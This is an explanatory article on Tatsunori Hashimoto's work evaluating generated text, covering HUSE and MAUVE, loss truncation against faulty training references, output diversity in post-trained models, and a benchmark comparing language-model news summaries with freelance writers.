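# Tatsunori Hashimoto on evaluating natural language generation and human–language model interaction

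## How can generated text be scored for both quality and diversity?

Tatsunori Hashimoto is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University. In a profile for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, he describes using statistical tools to make machine learning systems more robust and trustworthy, with a focus on worst-case performance. Part of this research concerns natural language generation, in which computers produce text such as headlines, summaries, stories and conversational replies. Improving such text requires a way to judge how good it is.

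A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities, and the model generates text by drawing one word at a time from these probabilities. A reference is a human-written text used as the answer to match in training or scoring, such as the headline a newspaper printed above a story. Other editors would have written other headlines, so a single reference is one sample from a reference distribution, which gives the probability that human writers, or chosen experts, would produce each possible text.

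In 2019 researchers scored generated text mainly by perplexity, word overlap and human ratings. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the words of the reference text. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, and lower is better. BLEU, which came from machine translation, and ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, measure word overlap by counting the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference. For human ratings, crowd workers read and grade outputs. All of these are static metrics, which score finished text without anyone using the system.

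Researchers were inconsistent in how they evaluated generated text. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) counted 26 papers on text generation at ACL 2018, the field's main conference. Six used only human ratings, fourteen combined them with a measure of diversity such as perplexity, and six used no human judgment.

### Where the older measures fail

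Human ratings do not measure variety. A model that copied sentences from its training data would receive excellent ratings, because people wrote those sentences, but it could produce nothing new. In *Diversity and coverage in natural language generation*, Hashimoto gives the example of dialogue systems that reply "I don't know" whenever possible. The reply is perfectly good, and a rater who reads one conversation at a time cannot tell that the system keeps repeating it.

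Perplexity has the opposite flaw. If an otherwise perfect model can't produce one sentence of the test set, it gives that sentence a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, although no reader would notice the gap. Occasional gibberish, however, barely raises perplexity. If one in ten outputs from an otherwise perfect model is gibberish, every good sentence has nine-tenths of the probability it should have, which raises perplexity by about half a percent for a twenty-word sentence.

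Overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE work acceptably for translation. But they agree poorly with human ratings in tasks with many different correct answers, and they do not measure whether a system can produce more than one of them.

Reporting two measures side by side did not solve the problem, because researchers usually took them from different versions of the system. They computed perplexity on the model's full range of probabilities but showed raters the output of beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial sentences at each step and returns the most probable result. The model's output was varied when sampled and good when beam-searched, but never both at once, so the paired scores were misleading. Counting the distinct phrases across all outputs does not help much either, because a system with a single memorized reply for each prompt can still produce plenty of them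 if the prompts differ.

### The best possible discriminator

Hashimoto and colleagues measure how well a discriminator can tell a model's sentences from reference sentences. Each sentence is drawn with equal probability from the reference distribution or the model, and the discriminator, which can be any rule that looks at the sentence, guesses its source. They define L* as twice the error rate of the best possible discriminator. If the model's distribution equals the reference distribution, no discriminator can do better than chance, so the error rate is one half and L* is 1. If the two distributions never overlap, L* is 0. The best discriminator can recognize gibberish as the model's and can recognize a human sentence that the model could never have written, so poor quality and poor diversity both lower L*.

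The best rule is easy to write down. Let p_ref be the probability of the sentence under the reference distribution and p_model its probability under the model, both for the given prompt. Since the coin is fair, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the sentence is a reference as

p_ref / (p_ref + p_model).

So the best rule guesses "reference" when p_ref is larger and "model" otherwise. This proves that these two probabilities suffice, since nothing else about the sentence, such as its grammar, topic or length, can improve the discriminator's guess.

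The rule errs only when the less likely source produced the sentence. Its error rate is therefore half the sum, over all sentences, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and L* is that sum without the half. The same quantity has another form:

L* = 1 − TV, where TV = ½ Σ |p_ref − p_model|.

TV is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, here averaged over prompts. It measures distinguishability, meaning how well the best possible classifier can tell model text from reference text. It also behaves sensibly where perplexity does not. If humans write the deleted sentence once in a thousand times, deleting it lowers L* from 1 to 0.999. (Kang and Hashimoto later built a training method, loss truncation, around the same distance.)

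### From the theory to a score

Researchers can compute p_model from the model, but nobody knows p_ref, because no archive records how often people would write a given headline for a given story. Hashimoto and colleagues used human ratings in place of p_ref. They asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how "typical" each sentence was in its context, from very typical down to invalid (for bad grammar or false facts), and averaged 20 ratings per sentence.

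To check the substitute, they used Reddit comments, which are short enough to recur, so a computer can count them. The average rating correlated with the logarithm of a comment's actual frequency at r = 0.92. This strongly supports the substitute, but the check is possible only for text that recurs; a headline that has appeared once has no frequency to compare with. An imperfect substitute adds only a limited error. If the exact pair of probabilities would add I bits of information about the best rule's verdict beyond what the substitutes carry, the resulting score exceeds L* by at most 2(1 − 2^(−I)), which is 0.13 for a tenth of a bit.

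The resulting score is HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect 100 reference sentences and 100 sentences from the model.
2. Give each sentence two coordinates: its average typicality rating from 20 workers, and its log-probability under the model divided by its length.
3. Rescale both coordinates to the same spread, then guess the source of each sentence from the sources of its 16 nearest neighbors among the others.
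4. Double the share of wrong guesses.

The workers earned a dollar for every 25 sentences, so the 4,000 ratings behind one score cost about $160 before fees.

Repeating the last two steps with the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, the quality part. Any further drop in error once the model's probabilities come in must, on the paper's reasoning, reflect missing diversity, because raters would already have spotted bad sentences. Hence

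HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

In a toy example, humans write four sentences, A, B, C and D, equally often, and the model writes only A. Raters find all four equally typical, so the ratings alone can't distinguish model from human, and HUSE-Q is a perfect 1. With the probabilities as well, B, C and D can be identified as human. Sentence A has a probability of 1 under the model and ¼ under the reference distribution, so the best guess for A is "model". That guess is wrong only when the sentence came from a human (probability ½) and the human wrote A (¼), so the error rate is 1/8 and L* is 0.25. If HUSE is taken to equal L* here, HUSE-D is also 0.25.

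### What lowering the temperature did

The main experiments varied temperature, a setting that makes a model favor its most likely words when low and sample more widely when high. At temperature t, the model draws each word in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1/t. If two candidate words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes these probabilities to about 0.88 and 0.12, and the effect compounds over a sentence.

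Hashimoto and colleagues tested systems on writing headlines for news articles (their summarization task), replying to Reddit comments, and writing final sentences for four-sentence stories. For the story endings, they also tested a retrieval system, which returns the best-matching ending from the training data.

| Task and setting | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
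| Summarization, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings, retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

By human ratings alone, lowering the temperature improves the headlines from mediocre to nearly indistinguishable from an editor's, but it halves the HUSE score. For a story about the Buffalo Bills football team sacking its president and general manager, the human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". At the lower temperature, the model gave that wording an extremely low probability, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two jobs. Raters graded the model's own, plainer headline as equally typical, so the gap between the model and the human writer showed up only in the probability.

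The drop in dialogue from 0.56 to 0.49 could be noise, since a rough binomial calculation with 200 sentences per score gives a standard error of about 0.06 for a HUSE near 0.5. The drop in summarization, from 0.53 to 0.26, is much too large to be noise. No method did well on story endings. Raters could spot the sampled ones almost every time, and the retrieval system scored higher on quality but lower on diversity. Single newswire sentences generated without a prompt scored best, with a HUSE of 0.86, which means that the classifier guessed wrong 43% of the time.

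Hashimoto and colleagues left beam search out of the experiments because its output varied so little that HUSE was roughly zero. They also advised that human ratings alone were good enough for evaluating models sampled at temperature 1.0, since these models always scored high on diversity. Later training methods have made this advice less reliable.

### How far to trust a HUSE score

A low HUSE score shows that some rule separates the model's text from human text, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is good. HUSE's classifier works from incomplete information, so it can't outperform the best possible classifier. This makes HUSE an upper bound on L*, apart from sampling error. Text with a high score may still contain a flaw that neither coordinate captures, such as a wrong date that raters overlook and to which the model assigns at least as much probability as the right one.

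The separate scores for quality and diversity are less reliable than the total score, because splitting the total assumes that raters catch every quality defect. A defect that raters miss but that shows up in the model's probabilities counts as a lack of diversity.

Careless raters can also distort the score. Up to a fifth of the ratings looked low-quality, although the errors did not seem to favor any particular kind of sentence. Ten raters per sentence were enough for the story endings, where the model's output was easy to spot, but summarization needed more than twenty. The score therefore requires more raters as models improve, which is a drawback for a tool meant to track progress.

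HUSE also reflects the view that a system should cover everything humans would write, but an editor needs only one good headline. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), most creative and open-ended tasks do reward varied output, though personalization favors sameness in some cases.

The largest practical obstacle today is access to the model's probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tabulates which commercial models return them. Anthropic's Claude models never have. Google introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 and withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro that November. When a developer asked about this on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply was that the 3.x models were working as intended. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. For OpenAI's current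 models, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities and temperature from their requests unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow.

Even partial access to a model's probabilities would not be enough, because HUSE needs the probability of a sentence that a human wrote. These services report probabilities only for the word the model chose and a few alternatives, at most five in the recent OpenAI models, and the human's words may not be among them. Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because the true probability of an answer is an average over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. In practice, HUSE now suits models that answer directly and whose weights anyone can download and run.

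### MAUVE, the automatic alternative

In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed a score that needs only samples of text, without raters or probabilities. They regard HUSE as complementary because of its cost. They also note that popular sampling methods exclude unlikely words, which gives many sentences a probability of zero, and that it is unclear how HUSE should handle these sentences.

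Zero probabilities are also a problem for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two distributions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is infinite if one distribution rules out something that the other produces. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing both the human distribution P and the model distribution Q with a blend, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. The divergence of Q from R is large when the model writes text that humans would not, and the divergence of P from R is large when humans write text that the model cannot. Varying λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve showing the trade-off between these errors. MAUVE is the area under that curve, after a rescaling that keeps it between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if P and Q are identical.

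Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the score is approximated. A language model (GPT-2 in the original work) turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 500 groups. The score is based on how differently the human and machine texts are distributed across these groups.

MAUVE's scores matched what researchers already knew about sampling. Text made by always taking the most likely next word, which tends to loop, scored 0.016. Plain sampling scored 0.882, and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely words that together make up a set share of the probability, scored 0.940. MAUVE's ranking of systems correlated at 0.952 with human judgments of which text was more human-like, compared with 0.833 for the best rival metric. This is a good result, but the test was narrow, covering only eight settings, all of them versions of GPT-2. With eight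 items, two rankings that differed only by two swapped pairs of neighbors would have a correlation of 0.952.

MAUVE is convenient, but it can miss a lack of variety among answers to a single prompt. Its groups pool texts from thousands of prompts, so a system with one fixed answer per prompt could still fill them in roughly the right proportions. HUSE would detect such a system because the fixed answer has a probability near 1 and the human answers have a probability near 0. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) distinguishes per-input diversity, the variety among answers to a single prompt, from across-input diversity, the variety among single answers to many prompts. Its experiments measure per-input diversity, which the paper describes as more relevant to uses such as story generation.

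### Diversity in current models

Recent studies of per-input diversity have found the same trade-off between quality and diversity as in 2019, this time caused by training rather than temperature. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model, from its base version, trained only to predict text, through the later stages that turn it into an assistant, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. On story writing, another language model preferred the finished assistants to the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. But the variety of meaning among the stories fell by 63%, from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories out of 16 to about 2.6. This may understate the loss, because every model ran at temperature 0.6 and the base model's developers recommend 1.0.

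Counting distinct phrases would have led to the opposite conclusion. For one of the assistants, that measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the same task, as the model used different wording for much the same story.

However, some of the variety in a base model's output is error. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted variety only among valid outputs and found that assistants beat base models on creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues made a similar correction on tasks with checkable answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the lost variety was a real narrowing among correct answers, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems. Since the two papers disagree about creative writing, the result must depend heavily on what counts as a valid story. HUSE does not require deciding that in advance, because a bad story lowers the model's quality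 score instead of being credited as variety.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discussed result. It sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1.0, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. If this is right, sampling at temperature 1.0 no longer guarantees diversity, and human ratings alone are no longer a reliable evaluation even at that temperature.

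Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have almost nothing in common. The current version of their paper calls those pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these also scored above 0.8. Part of the effect survives, since the pairs behind Jiang and colleagues' figures passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity, so the models can still produce at least some of the missing variety.

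Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so there is no reference distribution to compare the models with. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Nobody has measured how often human writers would do the same.

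## What happens when a model learns from faulty human-written examples?

HUSE measures how closely a model's text matches its references. But some references are faulty, and ordinary training teaches a model to imitate the faults. Kang and Hashimoto's *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) traced part of this problem to log loss, the quantity training usually minimizes. Their remedy, loss truncation, skips the training examples that the model assigns the lowest probability.

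### Why a few bad references matter

Log loss, like perplexity, becomes infinite if a model gives any reference a probability of zero, so the model must give some probability to every reference, including faulty ones. Li, Xu and colleagues point out in *Error Norm Truncation* (2023) that the least expected references also have the most influence on training, because the size of each correction is inversely proportional to the probability the model gave that reference. Total variation distance, by contrast, barely changes when a model ignores a few rare references.

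Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the difference by fitting one bell curve to two clusters of data, a main one of valid references at zero and a smaller one of invalid references to the right. Minimizing log loss stretches the curve across both clusters, so its peak lands at about 3, where there are almost no references. Minimizing total variation distance keeps the curve on the main cluster. Keeping only the most likely outputs doesn't fix the log-loss fit, because its most likely output is a bad one. A neural network is flexible enough to fit both clusters separately, but it then produces faulty text about as often as the training data contain it.

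To see how common such references are, Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs headlines with the first sentences of news articles. They found that 35% of the headlines included facts that were not in the text. For example, one article began with Microsoft unveiling a new operating system, and its headline added that the upgrade would be available on Thursday. The date may well be correct, but a model that learns to write such headlines must guess dates. This is a form of hallucination, the production of plausible but unsupported statements.

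The headlines with new facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. High loss was therefore a usable warning sign, at least above 40, where more than 80% of headlines needed new facts.

### A bound that tolerates bad data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the references to the model is

KL(p_ref ‖ p_model) = Σ p_ref log(p_ref / p_model).

It equals the log loss plus a term that depends only on the references, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Pinsker's inequality connects it to total variation distance:

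TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_ref ‖ p_model).

A low enough log loss guarantees that the model's text is hard to distinguish from the references. But if the model assigns zero probability to even one reference, the loss is infinite and no longer provides this guarantee.

Kang and Hashimoto remove a share c of the reference distribution and call the remainder p_t. This removal shifts the distribution by at most c in total variation distance, so the distance from the model to p_ref is at most its distance to p_t plus c. Squaring that sum, applying Pinsker's inequality to the squared distance, and replacing the distance in the cross term with its maximum of 1 gives

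TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p_model) + 2c + c².

Suppose a tenth of the references are bad, and the model gives them zero probability but matches the rest perfectly. The ordinary KL divergence is infinite. With c = 0.1, the divergence from the truncated data is zero, so the total variation distance is at most √0.21, or about 0.46, while the true distance is 0.1. Most of the gap comes from the cross term. Without squaring, the same argument gives TV ≤ √(½ KL(p_t ‖ p_model)) + c, and this bound is exactly 0.1 here.

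Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the published bound is uninformative once c passes about 0.41. The Gigaword experiment used c = 0.6. At that value, even the tighter version would guarantee only a distance of at most 0.6 for a model that fitted the remaining data perfectly. The mathematics is a reason to try truncation, but the evidence for this setting has to come from the experiments.

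### How loss truncation works

The training procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data with ordinary log loss. On Gigaword this took 100,000 updates, half the total. Losses mean little at the start of training, and even a headline with an unsupported fact can teach grammar.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that separates the highest share c from the rest. Update the cutoff every 10,000 examples.
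3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff, so that it no longer affects the model.

Kang and Hashimoto's algorithm defines c as the "fraction to drop", and their published code calls it "dropc", so a setting of 0.6 skips the 60% of headlines with the highest losses. If 35% of all headlines needed facts that weren't in the text, at least 25 of every 60 skipped headlines were fully supported by the text.

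For users who want only safe outputs, Kang and Hashimoto add rejection sampling. The model generates a batch of candidate headlines, keeps the fraction α with the lowest log loss (0.1 in the experiments), and returns one of these at random.

### What the headline experiments found

Kang and Hashimoto compared the resulting headlines with those from an ordinary model under several ways of choosing words.

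| Method | HUSE | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, full sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Loss truncation, full sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary training, 100 likeliest words only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The overall gain from truncation, 0.03, is too small to count as an improvement, because a rough binomial calculation with 312 headlines from each source gives a standard error of nearly 0.04 for each HUSE score. Kang and Hashimoto also used only nine raters per headline, although the original HUSE experiments had needed more than twenty for summarization. Truncation more clearly improved the trade-off between diversity and quality. Restricting the ordinary model to its 100 most likely words raised quality by a similar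 amount but reduced diversity four times as much.

In a separate test, crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. Truncation with rejection sampling averaged 3.79, ahead of human headlines at 3.63, beam search at 3.51 and full sampling from the ordinary model at 2.96. Human headlines scored low because the workers marked headlines down for facts outside the article, even true ones. It is unclear how much of the gain came from truncation, because Kang and Hashimoto did not test rejection sampling on the ordinary model. Choosing only high-probability headlines might have made that model more faithful too.

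Copying explains some of the improvement. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, found that truncation raised the faithfulness of Gigaword headlines from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of words taken from the article from 76.1% to 79.6%. They also trained ordinary models on groups of references that copied different amounts from the article. Interpolating between the two models with the closest levels of copying gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% at the same level as truncation. Truncation therefore did no better than ordinary training on references that copy more. The 0.6-point difference doesn't show that it did worse, since the ratings covered only 200 headlines per system.

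### Does a high loss mean an error?

The main objection to loss truncation is that a correct reference can have a high loss because it is unusual. For example, a model gave very little probability to "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which was a good headline. Skipping such examples teaches a model to avoid distinctive wording, which is consistent with the fall in HUSE-D.

Some faulty references also have a low loss. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, studied plain-language summaries of medical reviews from Cochrane, a health research organization. Some of the summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that the source text does not contain. Models trained on these summaries repeated the phrase with wrong dates. Most words in such a sentence are easy to predict, so the sentence's average loss does little to reveal the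 unsupported date.

Flores and Cohan fine-tuned BART, a pretrained text-generation model, on five summarization and simplification datasets. Before fine-tuning, references with unsupported names, dates or numbers had about the same loss as the others. After one pass through the data, their losses were higher on average, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. Flores and Cohan therefore tried skipping whole examples based only on the loss on these details. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained an unsupported detail.

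| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Cutoff based on details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical summaries) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| XSum (news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

Ordinary loss truncation helped on every dataset, so loss carries some information about errors. The new cutoff worked better on two datasets and worse on three. On XSum, unsupported details had a lower average loss than supported ones, 0.95 against 1.35, so the cutoff tended to remove the wrong examples. The large gain on Cochrane came with a drop in the ROUGE score from 37.6 to 21.8. For CNN/Daily Mail, deleting every reference sentence with an unsupported detail worked much better than either cutoff and reduced the rate to 32.0%.

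Li and colleagues try to separate unusual words from wrong ones by examining how the model spreads probability over the alternatives. Suppose the next word in the reference is "house", and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. If the remaining 0.9 is spread evenly over nine words such as "building" and "mansion", "house" is probably one of many good choices. If it is all on one other word, "house" is more likely to be a mistake. The log loss is 2.3 in both cases, so they instead use the error norm, the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities and a list with 1 for the reference word and 0 for all others. The error norm is 0.95 when the alternatives are spread out and 1.27 when there is only one. Their method skips individual words with a high error norm.

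They labeled the unsupported words in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines and found that the error norm separated these words from the rest more clearly than log loss did. They also added untranslated sentences to English–French training data. When the added sentences equaled half the original data, the BLEU score was 28.6 with ordinary training, 29.4 with loss truncation and 32.4 with error norm truncation. At 10%, however, skipping data did more harm than good, as ordinary training scored 34.9 and the two truncation methods about 33.

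A gentler approach is to give improbable words less weight instead of skipping them. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) justifies this by proving that the total variation distance between two distributions over whole texts is at most the expected sum of their word-by-word distances. Training can therefore reduce this upper bound one word at a time. In Li and colleagues' translation test, the method scored 34.3 at 10% noise and 30.3 at 50%. It lost less than truncation when there was little noise but gained less than error norm truncation when there was a lot.

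### Tracing errors to their source

Hashimoto later worked on a method that starts from the model's mistakes. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) argue that robust training is not a complete solution, because some errors in a large dataset will affect even the most robust method. They collect a few faulty outputs and correct them by hand. They briefly train one copy of the model on the corrected outputs and another on the faulty ones. A training example is suspect if its loss is higher under the copy trained on corrected outputs, because learning the correction makes that example harder to predict. They then train a classifier on the 500 most and 500 least suspect examples and use it to search the whole dataset for errors.

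They tested this on New York Times summaries, starting from 20 outputs that named people the article didn't mention. Removing 50,000 suspect examples and retraining reduced the rate of these errors from 18.05% to 5.24%, while ROUGE fell from 44.5 to 42.5. The method is less likely than loss truncation to discard a reference just because it is unusual. However, someone must first notice a type of error and correct examples of it. Removing data also may not help if the error comes from a misleading pattern in otherwise correct references.

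### Filtering data for current models

Faulty examples still affect larger models. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on data with 10% incorrect examples sharply reduced its accuracy and safety. How well loss identifies the examples to remove seems to depend on the model. In *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025), Li, Qiu and colleagues compared training objectives on 27 benchmarks. Objectives that gave less weight to improbable words, including some with a cutoff, beat log loss when the model was already strong in the subject, but log loss did better when the model was weak. This supports Kang and Hashimoto's decision to train normally first.

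Researchers still disagree about what to do with high-loss examples. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) treats examples that a model keeps getting wrong as failures of learning, and fixes these failures according to their cause instead of discarding the examples. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), on training robots from human corrections, filters out high-loss examples but warns that a high loss is not in itself evidence that the human acted wrongly. Its cutoff also has a fixed minimum, so the filter removes nothing if every loss in a batch is low, whereas loss truncation removes about the same share however clean the data are.

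Even perfect filtering would not eliminate hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under broad conditions a model trained on error-free text will still produce errors. To generate only true statements, a model must in effect tell true from false, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model's expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. Filtering by loss can't solve this, because a true birthday that appears once is as hard to predict as a false one. Better references can do more for summarization, where the article contains the facts the model needs.

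## Did language models match human writers at summarizing news?

Faulty references distort testing as well as training, because a model that writes better than the reference scores lower for differing from it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) measured both effects, then hired freelance writers for a fairer comparison. Hashimoto was the paper's last author. It appeared as a preprint in January 2023 and in a journal in 2024, but it covers models from 2022 or earlier.

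### How the benchmark worked

The articles came from two standard datasets, 100 from each. CNN/DM pairs CNN and Daily Mail stories with the bullet-point highlights that ran beside them. XSUM pairs BBC stories with their bold opening sentences, which the dataset's standard version removes from the articles. Both datasets use these texts as reference summaries, though they weren't written for that purpose.

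Ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Tsinghua University summarized the articles, in three sentences for CNN/DM and one for XSUM. In one setting, the prompt included five articles with their reference summaries as examples. The team also tested the six OpenAI models with the instruction alone. It compared the language models with two earlier systems, Pegasus and BRIO, whose developers had fine-tuned them on these datasets' reference summaries.

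Three crowd workers on Mechanical Turk graded each summary. They marked whether it was faithful, yes or no, so the average faithfulness score ranges from 0 to 1. They rated coherence (how well the summary fits together) and relevance (how well it selects the important content) from 1 to 5.

| Summaries | CNN/DM faithfulness | CNN/DM relevance | XSUM faithfulness | XSUM relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
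| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, no examples | 0.76 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 3.52 |
| Tuned GPT-3, 350 million, no examples | 0.88 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.87 |
| Tuned GPT-3, 175 billion, no examples | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, five examples | 0.99 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.03 |
| Tuned GPT-3, 175 billion, five examples | 0.98 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.33 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| The datasets' own references | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |

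### Instruction tuning mattered more than size

The models marked "tuned" in the table had instruction tuning, which is further training to follow written instructions. When neither was given examples, the smallest tuned model beat an untuned model 500 times its size on every measure in the table. The untuned model often did not follow the instruction. Given a story about a £140,000 Hermès handbag, it contradicted the article by writing that the bag was the most expensive in the world. It then added a question about the article's main idea.

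Much of the gap arose because the untuned models didn't follow the request, not because they couldn't summarize. Five examples raised the large untuned model's relevance on CNN/DM from 3.50 to 4.34 and its faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99. Size did help among untuned models given examples, with relevance rising from 3.85 for the smallest GPT-3 to 4.17 for the middle one and 4.34 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to summarization without examples.

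The researchers also had to infer the tuned models' sizes and training details from the names OpenAI gave them. They suggest three possible reasons for these models' success: good summaries in the tuning data, training on human preferences, and training on many different tasks. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, the tuned models had in effect already been trained for the task being tested.

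### The references were worse than the models

Crowd workers judged only 37% of XSUM references faithful, compared with 97% of the best model's summaries. XSUM removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference, but that sentence often contains names and numbers that don't appear in the rest of the article. Many of Kang and Hashimoto's Gigaword headlines also contained unsupported details. The CNN/DM references scored higher for faithfulness but only 3.20 for coherence, because they were originally separate bullet points.

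Models quickly picked up the fault in the XSUM references. When the best model was given five of them as examples, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77, although its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. Pegasus, which was trained on many thousands of them, scored 0.57 for faithfulness. The older systems are therefore hard to judge, because fine-tuning on better summaries might have made them much more competitive. Earlier comparisons also underrated human writers by using these references to represent their work.

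The references also affected ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) points out that exact matching already penalizes good paraphrases. To see whether ROUGE-L was still useful, the benchmark team ranked the systems by ROUGE-L and by human grades, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

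For relevance on CNN/DM, ROUGE-L's tau was 0.72, meaning the rankings agreed on about 86% of pairs. For faithfulness on XSUM, tau was −0.27 and the rankings agreed on only about 37% of pairs, so the system with the lower ROUGE-L score was more faithful more often than not. Four other reference-based metrics also correlated negatively with faithfulness on XSUM. For coherence on XSUM, where the references were decent, ROUGE-L's tau reached 0.71. When the team replaced the XSUM references with summaries by freelance writers, the correlation with faithfulness became much more positive.

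Even on CNN/DM, ROUGE-L gave higher scores to the fine-tuned systems than to language models that people rated at least as highly. It was more useful for comparing language models with each other, where a model that scored more than 0.05 higher usually also got better human ratings.

### The comparison with freelance writers

To set a better human standard, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers through Upwork who had experience with blog posts, landing pages and product descriptions. The writers earned $4 per article for about 15 minutes' work. They summarized 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. The best model, the largest tuned GPT-3, tended to exceed word limits, so the team asked it for 25 words to get about 50.

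The two sets of summaries differed in style. The model copied longer passages from the article than the writers did, averaging 12.1 words compared with 2.07. In a sample of ten pairs, the model sometimes copied whole sentences, but the writers never did.

Six judges, one of whom had also written summaries, then compared 100 pairs without knowing which summary was the model's. They could call a pair equally good. Overall, they liked the writers' and the model's summaries equally. They also saw little difference in how many facts the summaries contained, choosing the writers' version as more informative 51.1% of the time.

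However, the judges rarely agreed about which summary in a pair was better. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if judges always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than randomly shuffled verdicts would. It was 0.07 for overall preference, so the judges disagreed 93% as often as chance would predict. Alpha was 0.32 for the narrower question of which summary had more facts.

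The judges may have split evenly and agreed so little because the summaries were so close in quality that each verdict was nearly random, or because the judges had firm but different tastes that canceled out. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation. They cite the judge who had also been a writer, who paraphrased heavily but preferred the model's more copied summaries 57% of the time. This is weak evidence of a firm taste, because over 100 pairs without ties, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

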